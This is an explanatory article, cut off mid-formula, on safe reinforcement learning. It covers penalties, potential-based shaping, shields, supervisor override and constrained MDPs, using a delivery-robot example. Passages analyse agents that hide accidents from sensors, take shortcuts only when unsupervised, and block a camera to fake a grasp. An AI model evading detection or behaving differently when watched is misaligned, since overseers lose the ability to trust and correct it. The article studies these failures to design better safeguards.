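# Reward shaping, safe exploration and supervisor override in reinforcement learning

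## Where a safety measure can act on a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high numerical score. Engineers have applied it to board games, driving, manufacturing, trading and health care. Outside a game or simulator, trial and error can cause real harm, because the agent finds out that an action is harmful by taking it. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to limit this harm. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines its goal as maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints during training and deployment.

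### States, rewards and policies

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

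The agent aims for a high total reward over time, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count towards it. This total, called the return, is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ the reward one step later. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so discounting favours speed. A value function gives the agent's expected return from each state under a particular policy.

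A delivery robot must choose between two routes. The Short route earns a reward of 10 and carries a 0.1 probability of an accident, while the Long route earns 6 and never leads to an accident. Each accident counts as one unit of cost, a measure of harm that is separate from the reward, so the robot receives its 10 for the Short route even if it has an accident. Each delivery is a complete run of the task, so the return equals the reward, and the policy that maximizes return is to take the Short route every time. Over a thousand deliveries, this policy earns 10,000 points and causes about 100 accidents, while always taking the Long route earns 6,000 points and causes none.

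### Exploration and its accidents

An agent that always repeats the best action it knows can miss a better one. If the robot starts with no preference between the routes and happens to drive Long first, it receives a reward of 6, prefers Long from then on, and never discovers the reward of 10 on the other route. Learning algorithms therefore make the agent explore. A common method, ε-greedy exploration, usually takes the best action found so far, but with a small probability ε it takes a random action, regardless of whether that action is dangerous.

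Kushwaha and colleagues trace worst-case formulations of this problem back to 1994, well before the field's recent successes. Later proposals required that the agent always earn some minimum reward (2008), or that it remain able to return to a safe state with high probability (2012). In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed safe exploration among five research problems about accidents. Their example was a cleaning robot that should experiment with mopping strategies without trying a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They observed that real projects often got by with hard-coded rules, such as a collision-avoidance routine that takes over a robot helicopter when it flies too low, but they expected such rules to fail in settings like a power grid, where designers cannot list every possible failure in advance. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic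 and colleagues stated the requirement more strictly, saying that the agent should respect its safety constraints from the start of learning as well as in normal operation.

The delivery robot causes accidents both because it explores and because its reward doesn't count accidents. A robot that picks its route by coin toss has about 50 accidents per thousand deliveries, while the fully trained robot has about 100, so learning from this reward makes it more dangerous. Amodei and colleagues treat a wrong objective and harm during learning as separate problems. A remedy for one may not help with the other.

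### Three learning rules

How an agent responds to a safety measure depends partly on how it learns. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divides methods that learn without a model of the environment into two groups. Value-based methods estimate how good each action is and derive the policy from those estimates. Policy optimisation methods adjust the policy directly.

Q-learning is value-based. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, it moves the old estimate part of the way towards

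r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the new state. The update thus credits the agent with the best next action, even if the agent in fact does something else. For this reason Q-learning counts as off-policy: it learns about the best policy while the agent follows another. When the estimates sit in a table, they converge to the correct values provided that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the size of the updates shrinks at a suitable rate. For safety this is an awkward condition, since "every action" includes the harmful ones.

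Sarsa uses almost the same update as Q-learning but replaces the maximum with Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action chosen by the agent's current policy, exploration included. This makes it on-policy. Suppose the new state offers one action worth 8 and another worth −2, r is 0, γ is 0.9, and the agent takes the bad action one time in ten. Q-learning's target is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, while Sarsa's averages 0.9 × (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2)) = 6.3 because it takes the occasional bad action into account.

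In a standard teaching example, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 for a fall, and makes a random move one time in ten. Q-learning learns the shortest path, right along the edge, so the agent keeps falling off when it explores. Sarsa learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training. It does so because random moves make the edge dangerous, so if the designer gradually reduces exploration to zero, both methods end up with the path along the edge.

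Policy-gradient methods belong to the other group and represent the policy as a set of adjustable action probabilities. After each episode, the algorithm makes the actions taken more likely if the return was good and less likely if it was bad, usually compared with a baseline such as the average return. For example, a delivery robot that starts out choosing the Short and Long routes equally often averages 8 points. A Short trip scores 2 points above that average and a Long trip 2 below, so the probability of choosing Short rises with each round of updates.

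The unprotected robot learns to drive Short under all three rules. Q-learning and Sarsa make identical updates here because no second action follows the first. They differ only in tasks with at least two decisions in a row.

### Reward, objective, action, supervisor

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article, sorts the field into three categories: reshaping the reward, adding a separate cost function, and blocking unsafe actions as the agent runs. Letting a supervisor take over from the agent adds a fourth, because it relies on a person's judgement where the others rely on a formula.

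Changing the reward is the simplest option. The designer subtracts a penalty when the robot has an accident, or whenever it sets off on the Short route. The learning algorithm stays the same, but deliveries and accidents now both count toward a single total reward.

The designer can instead change the objective while still counting accidents separately. In a constrained MDP (CMDP), the agent maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost within a set limit. Many CMDP algorithms adjust the weight on cost, called the multiplier, during training.

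A shield is an automatic component that removes or replaces unsafe actions before they reach the environment, without changing the reward or the objective. Engineers compute it from a model of the environment. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one. Control engineers often use a similar component, called a safety filter, for continuous quantities such as torque or speed.

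Langlois and Everitt (2021) point out in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that a human overseer may step in when dangers are hard to specify formally. An override replaces the agent's action with an action from a human supervisor or from a system trained to imitate one. But Amodei and colleagues recognized early on that an exploring agent may take too many risky actions for people to check, or take them too fast for people to judge.

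Penalties and budgets are soft, meaning that the robot can still take the Short route under either. A penalised robot still drives Short if what remains of the 10 after the penalty exceeds 6. A budget limits only the average cost, so if the designer allows 0.1 units per delivery, the robot may drive Short every time and satisfy the constraint even though about one delivery in ten ends in an accident. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast such budgets with instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step, for instance because exceeding a torque limit once can ruin a robot arm. Learning algorithms have difficulty meeting these constraints, and engineers often enforce them with a safety filter outside the algorithm.

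Shields and overrides, by contrast, are hard limits on action. An action that the shield or the supervisor stops does not reach the environment, whatever the policy has learned. This guarantee is limited because it does not directly cover outcomes. If the model behind a shield wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield gives no protection there. Some shields also allow actions below a set risk threshold. A threshold of 0.05 blocks the Short route, while a threshold of 0.2 allows it and leaves the robot's accident rate unchanged. A supervisor can stop an action only if they notice the problem in time.

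When a shield or override sits between the policy and the environment, the action the policy chose (the proposed action) can differ from the action the machine carries out (the executed action). Langlois and Everitt model this difference as a modified-action MDP (MAMDP), which includes an explicit rule for turning proposed actions into executed ones. If the robot proposes Short, a shield substitutes Long, and the reward is 6, the learning algorithm has to assign that reward to one of the two routes. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends assigning it to the executed action, Long. Assigning it to Short would make proposing Short look exactly as good as proposing Long.

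### During training, and after the protection has gone

Each of these methods raises three questions that need separate answers: whether the agent is safe while it trains, whether it is safe after the protection is removed, and what behaviour the method rewards.

A penalty for accidents does little to make training safe, because the robot has to have accidents before it can learn from the penalty. On average, the first crash happens on the tenth Short trip, and one crash is too little data for a reliable estimate. A shield that blocks Short from the first delivery prevents all of these accidents.

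Removing the protection can reverse the ranking. A large enough penalty changes the policy itself, so the trained robot takes the Long route even when nobody is watching. The shielded robot may have learned nothing about accidents, because its reward still leaves them out. If it keeps exploring without the shield, it will find the 10 points on the Short route. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by keeping the shield in place during both learning and deployment. This is harder to arrange when the protection is a human supervisor. Langlois and Everitt describe a supervisor who keeps an autonomous car on the road during training but is absent afterwards, and they argue that the policy should not learn to rely on such interventions.

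### What counts as an incentive

In this literature, an incentive is a behaviour that the learning rule favours because it raises the quantity being optimised. This is narrower than the everyday sense of the word, which suggests motives. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe incentives as secondary objectives that arise from the goal and the environment together. For example, an agent that plays Pong for points has an incentive to send the ball where the opponent cannot reach it, although its designers never rewarded this directly.

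*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formally defines one kind of incentive. A feature of the environment carries a "response incentive" if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that a change in the feature would change the agent's decision in at least some circumstances. The definition refers to policies and expected scores, and it needs no claim about what the agent wants. Because it describes optimal policies, a half-trained agent may not yet show the behaviour. Langlois and Everitt add that learning rules that optimise the same objective in an ordinary MDP can optimise different ones when something, such as a supervisor, modifies the agent's actions, so two agents with the same task and supervisor can have different incentives.

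One of the small test environments that Leike and colleagues built shows how an incentive can work against the designer's purpose. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. It can take a shortcut across a tile where it loses 30 points if a supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. The supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The designers wanted the agent to take the long way every time, but the policy with the highest reward does so only when the supervisor is present.

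## Penalties and shaping terms in the reward

The 30 points that the agent loses on the shortcut tile are a penalty, a negative reward for behaviour the designer wants to prevent. Many researchers call this "reward shaping". For instance, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the term for any reward engineering that encourages safe actions. In its older technical sense, shaping means adding reward terms that help an agent learn its original task faster, and the best-known kind has been proven to leave the best policy unchanged. A penalty for accidents, by contrast, works only if it changes the best policy.

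### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Many tasks pay nothing until the agent reaches a goal, and an agent that starts with random moves may take a very long time to get there once. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell proposed in 1999, adds small rewards along the way. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher nearer the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

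F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In the sum of the shaping terms, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final state has potential 0, the sum is −Φ(s₀) regardless of what the agent did along the way. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

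Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, lists the conditions under which potential-based shaping keeps the best policy the same. The potential must stay fixed during learning or change only in a prescribed way. It must also be bounded in tasks that never end. In tasks that do end, the agent's last action must not affect the final potential, so designers usually set that potential to 0. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of added reward guarantees the same best policy when the designer knows nothing about the environment's transitions and rewards.

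Suppose a designer tries to use potentials to keep the delivery robot off the Short route. Each trip now has two steps, entering a road and arriving. The depot has potential 2, the Long road 5, the Short road 1 and the destination 0, with γ = 0.9. Entering the Long road adds 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 to the reward, while entering the Short road subtracts 1.1. Arriving then subtracts 5 on the Long road and 1 on the Short road. The discounted total is −2 on both routes, so the Short route keeps its whole advantage, and no other choice of potentials would change that.

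Shaping affects what the agent tries first. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a Q-learning agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with the potential Φ(s) added to its value estimates. Given the same experiences, both agents make identical updates, and they choose actions with the same probabilities under ε-greedy exploration. The shaping therefore amounts to a starting guess, which experience gradually corrects. That guess can save a great deal of time or send the agent exploring in the wrong direction, depending on how good it is.

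That early period matters for safety. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a small grid with a line of lava and a single gap. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. One potential measured distance from the goal along the shortest path around the lava. It raised the final success rate from 76% to 93% for agents with the wider of two fields of view. Another potential used straight-line distance. It brought no clear gain in learning and raised the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 training steps to 53%, from 22.5% without shaping.

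The extra deaths follow from the formula because both potentials were negative everywhere except in final states, where they had to be 0, and lava is a final state. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava therefore earned a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode the difference cancels, so dying is never the best policy, but an untrained agent responds to the rewards of single steps. Potential-based shaping can steer exploration, for better or worse, but it cannot rule out any action. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar also lowered the potential of the cells next to the lava, as a designer might do to mark a danger zone, early deaths stayed at 56%.

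### The bicycle that rode in circles

Other shaping terms can change the best policy by accident. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent with a version of Sarsa to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

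If an agent earns one point per metre of progress towards a distant goal and loses none for moving away, it would earn about 40 points a lap by moving in a circle with a radius of 20 metres, because half of each lap brings it closer to the goal. A potential-based reward would subtract those 40 points during the other half. The agent can still earn points for single steps of a loop, but it gains nothing overall by going round.

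Khabibullaev and Dandekar produced the same failure on their grids. They took the straight-line distance that had served as a potential and rewarded the agent for every step closer, with no deduction for steps away. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells earned about 2 points in discounted reward, roughly as much as reaching the goal, and none of 20 agents learned the task. On the lava grid, only 8% of the agents' early episodes ended in death, far fewer than without any bonus, but a low accident rate can simply mean that the agent has stopped attempting the task.

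The general mistake is to reward a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a small reward for the means can be enough to cause failure. In its example, the agent must pass through an unpleasant intermediate state, with a reward of −1 per step, to reach a goal with a large reward M. After the goal, it spends a long time in a neutral state before it can try again. If the designer gives the intermediate state a bonus of M/20, the best policy under the modified reward is to stay there forever, which is the worst available policy under the true reward.

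Reward functions written by language models carry the same risk. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the rewards generated in its experiments are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy, and that bonuses given at every step can reward an agent for delaying the end of the task.

### How large a penalty must be

A penalty is meant to change the best policy, but it does so only if it is large enough. If the delivery robot loses p points per accident, the Short route is worth 10 − 0.1p on average and the Long route is still worth 6, so Long is better only when p exceeds 40. At p = 30, Short is worth 7, and the trained robot still takes it every time. The penalty then prevents no accidents and lowers the robot's score by about 3,000 points per thousand deliveries.

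The threshold depends on numbers the designer may not know. If Short led to an accident on 5% of trips instead of 10%, the penalty would have to exceed 80.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, prove a more general result. Their agent keeps a running total of cost as part of its state, much as an electric car has to track its remaining charge, and it pays λ points per unit of cost in any episode whose total exceeds a limit. With λ = 0 the agent ignores cost. With an infinite λ, its best policy never exceeds the limit. In between, the average cost is sure to stay within the limit if λ is at least

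(Ψ* − Ψ̄) / φ*,

where Ψ* is the best return without any limit, Ψ̄ is the best return of a policy that never exceeds the limit, and φ* is the limit minus the largest average cost that episodes within the limit can contribute. For the delivery robot and a limit of 0.05 accidents per delivery, this gives (10 − 6) / 0.05 = 80. A penalty of 80 is certainly enough, though anything above 40 would do.

To compute this bound, the designer needs the best returns with and without the limit, which are usually what the learning algorithm is meant to find. Jiang and colleagues instead start with a high λ and cut it by 5% whenever recent episodes have stayed within the limit, down to a fixed minimum. Constrained MDP methods build in this kind of adjustment.

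They reduce λ because too large a penalty can make doing nothing the best policy. This can't happen to the delivery robot, since its Long route never leads to an accident. But if Long caused one accident per thousand trips, any penalty above 6,000 would make the route worth less than zero, and the robot would do best to stay in the depot. Even with a somewhat smaller penalty, one accident early in training could push the robot's estimate for Long far below zero. A robot that mostly repeats its best-known action would then rarely leave the depot to correct that estimate.

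*CycleRL* (2026) describes a bicycle controller that earns a constant reward for every moment it operates without falling. Its designers gave more weight to the rewards for speed and heading so that the agent would not settle on a "stand-still" policy. A bonus for staying up has to be balanced against the speed and heading rewards, just as a penalty for falling would.

### Learning about harm by causing it

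Like the delivery robot, Jiang and colleagues' agent has to cause harm before it can learn to avoid harmful actions from penalties. It picks actions by their current estimated value, without checking whether they might break the cost limit.

The number of accidents this takes depends on the size of the penalty. At p = 50, Short is only 1 point worse than Long on average, but a single Short trip earns either 10 points or −40, with a standard deviation of 15. The robot needs about 225 Short trips before the typical error of its average shrinks to 1 point, the size of the gap, and those trips cause about 22 accidents. At p = 200 the gap is 16 points, and the typical error shrinks to that size after 14 trips, with one or two accidents. Larger penalties barely reduce the number of accidents further, since the robot still needs at least one to learn from.

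The lava experiments show this learning curve in a harsher setting. Without shaping, agents died in 61% of their earliest episodes and in about 2% at the end of training. Agents also don't always retain what they learn from penalties. An Atari-playing agent kept causing catastrophes despite a penalty for each one.

A designer can give the agent a substitute for real harm to learn from. The agent can have its accidents in a simulator, if the simulator is accurate enough. The designer can also penalise warning signs such as hard braking, which happen more often than collisions and do less damage. Another option is to penalise the attempt itself. A 5-point penalty for setting off on the Short route makes the route worth 5 points from the first trip, without requiring an accident. Penalties for proposing actions that a shield blocks work the same way. But to penalise attempts, the designer must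 know in advance which actions are dangerous, and it may then be simpler to block them.

### A penalty counts only detected harm

The robot loses points only for accidents that a sensor reports. If the sensor misses half of all accidents at random, the effective penalty is halved. The designer can correct for this by raising p above 80, which makes Long the better route.

The problem is worse if the robot can influence the sensor. At p = 50 with full detection, Short is worth 5 and Long 6, so the penalty makes the robot choose Long. If the robot can give up 1 point per delivery to halve the chance of detection, perhaps by taking a lane with poor camera coverage, Short is worth 10 − 2.5 − 1 = 6.5 and the robot chooses it instead. In 1,000 deliveries, the robot then has about 100 accidents, of which the designer records about 50.

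| Penalty per detected accident | Short, full detection | Short, detection halved | Long | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 8.5 | 6 | Short, full detection |
| 30 | 7 | 7.5 | 6 | Short, detection halved |
| 50 | 5 | 6.5 | 6 | Short, detection halved |
| 100 | 0 | 4 | 6 | Long |

When the penalty is below 20 points, hiding an accident loses the robot more reward than it saves. Between 20 and 60, hiding increases the robot's reward, and the penalty doesn't make the robot any safer. The Long route earns the most reward only when the penalty is above 60. A designer who computed the original threshold of 40 and added a margin of 10 would set the penalty at 50, and the robot would hide its accidents.

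The incentive disappears if no action available to the robot affects detection, for instance because an independent party records the accidents. It also disappears if hiding reduces the reward enough. At p = 50, a reduction of more than 1.5 points makes Long the best choice again. A higher penalty helps as long as some accidents are still detected. If the robot could avoid detection completely by giving up 1 point, Short would be worth 9 at any penalty. The designer can also penalise the hiding itself, but this requires a second sensor to detect it.

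The robot can learn to hide accidents just by trying the poorly covered lane often enough for the learning algorithm to register a higher average reward. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. OpenAI reported a similar case from a 2017 experiment in which human evaluators judged a robot's attempts to grasp objects. The robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Developers of language models face the same difficulty when they penalise misbehaviour that a monitor detects.

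### Harms the designer cannot list

A penalty also requires the designer to have thought of the harm. The designer of the delivery robot may penalise collisions but forget about damage to flower beds. Side-effect penalties address this by discouraging changes to the agent's surroundings in general, so the designer does not have to list each forbidden change. Penalising every change would penalise the delivery itself, so these methods try to single out the changes that matter.

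Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli presented in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), looks at what the agent could still achieve. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random, and the agent learns a value function Qᵢ for each one alongside its real task. Apart from a scaling factor, its reward for taking action a in state s becomes

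r(s, a) − λ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing. The agent pays whenever an action makes it much more or much less able to reach the auxiliary goals than it would have been had it waited. Breaking something closes off many possible goals, and acquiring a powerful tool opens many up, so both are expensive.

One of their experiments used a box-pushing task based on the test environments of Leike and colleagues. The shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where the agent can never move it again. A slightly longer path leaves the box movable, and the reward doesn't depend on the box. An ordinary Q-learning agent took the shortest path, but an agent with the added penalty and randomly generated auxiliary goals took the longer one. Pushing the box into the corner would have made every goal that depended on its position unreachable, while a reversible push changed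 the auxiliary values much less. The designers did not have to specify that boxes matter, although the auxiliary values are far easier to learn in a grid this small than on a city street.

One objection is that such a penalty can reward an agent for undoing its own good work. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues illustrate this with a vase on a conveyor belt, which will fall and break unless the agent takes it off. If the penalty compares the world with how it would have looked had the agent never acted, the rescued vase counts as a side effect, because without the agent it would have broken. Once the agent has collected its reward for the rescue, it can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

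Comparing each action with doing nothing from the present moment on, as the formula above does, removes the reason to undo the rescue. Once the vase is off the belt, waiting leaves it intact, and putting it back counts as a new change with its own penalty. But this comparison also treats inaction as harmless at every step, which suits a box on a grid better than a delivery robot halfway across a junction, where doing nothing may cause an accident. The designer also still has to choose a λ high enough to stop the agent from pushing the box into the corner but low enough that the agent still moves.

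## Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) lets the operator state how much harm is acceptable and leaves the size of the penalty to the learning algorithm. This helps because people usually don't know how large a penalty should be. The operator of the delivery robot may have a firm view on how many accidents are acceptable but no idea how many points to subtract for each one.

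### Reward, cost and budget

A CMDP adds to an ordinary MDP a cost function c, which assigns a number to the harm done at each step, and a budget d. For a policy π, let J(π) be the expected return and J_C(π) the expected discounted sum of costs. The agent's task is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

If several kinds of harm matter, each can have its own cost function and budget. A policy is feasible if it stays within every budget.

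Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), proposed constrained Markov decision processes as the standard model for safe exploration. They argued that a designer cannot work out which penalty matches a given safety requirement without running the learning algorithm. They also pointed out that there is usually a level of harm below which further reductions hardly matter. A budget can express that level, while a penalty keeps reducing the reward for every remaining accident.

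Suppose the operator allows 0.05 accidents per delivery. If the robot takes the Short route with probability q, it averages 6 + 4q points and 0.1q accidents per delivery, so q can be at most 0.5. The best policy is to choose the route by tossing a fair coin before each trip, which earns an average of 8 points. A robot that always takes the same route can stay within the limit only by taking the Long route, which earns 6 points.

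An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a best policy that needs no randomness, but the best policy for a CMDP may have to choose some actions at random. When the designer knows the transition probabilities and the task is small, linear programming finds the best policy directly. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that this works because expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of how often the agent takes each action in each state. A learning agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it needs another method.

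### Adjusting the price of harm

Many learning algorithms turn the constrained problem back into a penalised one. They combine the reward and the budget into a single formula, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The multiplier λ is a price per unit of cost and is never negative. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises L is the one that maximises the ordinary return with reward r − λc. Any standard learning algorithm can train on that reward. A primal-dual method then searches for the right λ in a loop:

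1. Train the policy for a while on the reward r − λc.
2. Run the policy and measure its average cost J_C.
3. Replace λ with λ + η(J_C − d), or with 0 if the result is negative. The step size η sets how fast λ changes.
4. Return to step 1 with the new λ.

The Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily costs are penalized, rises while the agent's cost exceeds the limit and falls while it is below the limit. Developers of language models have used the same method with costs learned from human feedback.

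For the delivery robot, the Lagrangian is

L = 6 + 0.05λ + q(4 − 0.1λ).

As with a fixed penalty, the robot does best to drive Short every time if λ is below 40 and Long every time if λ is above 40. At exactly 40 the bracket is zero, so all values of q are equally good. Therefore, no fixed value of λ makes the coin toss better than both pure routes.

Suppose η is 120, so that λ moves by 6 points per round, and the robot fully adapts to each new value of λ. It drives Short for seven rounds while λ climbs from 0 to 36. When λ reaches 42, it switches to Long. Its cost drops to zero, so λ falls back to 36 and the robot returns to Short, alternating from then on. Averaged over many rounds, it drives Short half the time and meets the budget, apart from the excess accidents in the early rounds. But a designer who stops the loop and deploys the current policy gets a robot that either has twice the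 permitted number of accidents or never uses the Short route.

### Limiting the swings

In practice, policies change gradually, so the cost and the Lagrange multiplier tend to oscillate slowly, each following the other. Researchers have tried to limit these oscillations by controlling how far the policy moves in one update or by changing how the multiplier responds to the cost.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) took the first approach. The algorithm, CPO, collects a batch of experience and uses it to predict how reward and cost would change under slightly different policies. It considers only policies inside a "trust region", where the action probabilities stay close to the current ones. It picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those predicted to stay within the budget. If there are none, it takes a step aimed only at reducing cost.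 CPO also computes a new multiplier at each update, which avoids the delay of waiting for an old value to adjust.

Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how badly one exact update can break the budget:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)².

Here δ is the size of the trust region, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one action. The bound is loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the budget by 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never be more than 100, so the bound rules out nothing here. The practical algorithm also approximates the exact update. The support for CPO therefore comes mainly from experiments.

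In one of those experiments, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. CPO held the cost of the simplest robot almost exactly at the limit. A primal-dual method kept a four-legged "ant" roughly within its limit until about the 350th update, when the ant learned to run and its cost rose sharply before the multiplier had adjusted. Fixed penalties did worse on the same task. With a penalty of 1 the ant incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 it avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward.

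Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, changed the multiplier instead. They observed that the usual update adds up past violations, which makes it what engineers call an integral controller. Such a controller reacts late, because the sum takes time to build up, and it overshoots, because the sum takes time to run down again. They added the two other terms of a standard PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

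λ = K_P(J_C − d) + K_I · I + K_D · D,

again with a minimum of 0. I is the running sum of violations, which also cannot fall below 0. D is the increase in cost since the last round, or 0 if the cost fell. The three constants K set the strength of each response.

For example, suppose the budget is 25 and the cost rises from 25 to 40 in one round after a period without violations. With K_I = 0.01 alone, λ becomes 0.15. With K_P = K_D = 0.1 as well, it jumps to 3.15. Once the cost returns to 25, the proportional and derivative terms drop to zero, leaving only the slower integral term.

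In a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, the proportional term damped most of the oscillation, and the derivative term removed the overshoot. A large K_I alone also stopped the oscillation, but λ then swung between extremes from one update to the next, and the robot earned less reward. The advantage of PID control may depend on the task. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary multiplier in its comparisons, even after considerable tuning.

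### When the right price does not determine the policy

Better control of λ does not remove the robot's indifference at λ = 40. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes how the same problem arises in a task with many decisions. An agent moves between a base and two regions it must monitor. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The agent can solve the task by tossing a coin to choose between its two available moves, because it then spends a third of its time in each place.

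Suppose a designer tries to produce this behaviour with fixed rewards of 1 point per step at the base, λ₁ in the first region and λ₂ in the second. If both weights are below 1, the agent earns the most by returning to the base every second step, which leaves half its time for two regions that together need two thirds. If either weight is above 1, it earns the most by staying permanently in the region with the larger weight. The coin-tossing policy is optimal only when both weights equal 1, but then every step earns 1 point and all policies are equally good. Maximising reward therefore won't necessarily lead a learning algorithm to the one that meets the requirements.

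This is consistent with a theorem in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), in which Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero for a broad class of CMDPs. For any λ ≥ 0, the maximum of the Lagrangian is at least as high as the best feasible return, because the term −λ(J_C − d) is never negative for a feasible policy. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these maxima and the best feasible return. For the robot, the maximum is 10 − 0.05λ for λ up to 40 and 6 + 0.05λ for larger λ. Its lowest value is 8, at λ = 40. The coin toss also earns 8, so the gap is zero.

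But the theorem is about the value of the best policy, and many policies can share that value in the Lagrangian. In the monitoring problem with both weights at 1, the Lagrangian equals 1 − ⅓ − ⅓ = ⅓ for every policy, which is the share of time the best feasible policy spends at the base. The right weights therefore give the maximum reward achievable within the constraints, but not a policy that achieves it. They also measure how much reward a looser budget would add. Raising the robot's budget from 0.05 to 0.06 would add 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 points per delivery.

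The theorem holds only approximately when a neural network represents the policy. It can fail when the designer is unsure of the transition probabilities and wants the budget to hold for a range of them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap, which closes when the range shrinks to a single model. In such cases, even the best λ can give the wrong value.

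Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the monitoring problem by making the multipliers part of the agent's state. During training, the agent learns how to act in each place for many values of λ₁ and λ₂. After training, the multipliers keep changing in response to what the agent does, so λ₁ tracks how far the agent's time in the first region has fallen below the required third. When λ₁ grows large enough, the agent goes to that region and stays until the deficit has shrunk. In their simulation, the agent's share of time in the first region averaged a third over all rounds, though it was never exactly a third in any single round.

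The long-run averages provably satisfy the constraints with probability one if some policy can satisfy them with some margin and the measured rewards are unbiased. The average reward comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the step size and B bounds how far a one-step reward can lie from its required average. A smaller step size therefore brings the agent closer to the optimum but makes the multipliers respond more slowly.

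For the delivery robot, this method would update λ after every trip. An accident raises λ by 0.95η and a trip without one lowers it by 0.05η, so it takes 19 clean trips to offset an accident. The robot drives Short while λ is below 40 and Long while it is above. Since Short trips average one accident in ten, the robot makes about ten Short trips and ten Long ones per accident. This is the required half-and-half mixture, but the robot needs a working accident counter for as long as it operates. The designer could instead save the policies from many training rounds and pick one at random for each trip, which is easy with two routes but impractical with thousands of large neural networks.

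Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, put the accumulated violation z itself into the state. The agent's reward becomes

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

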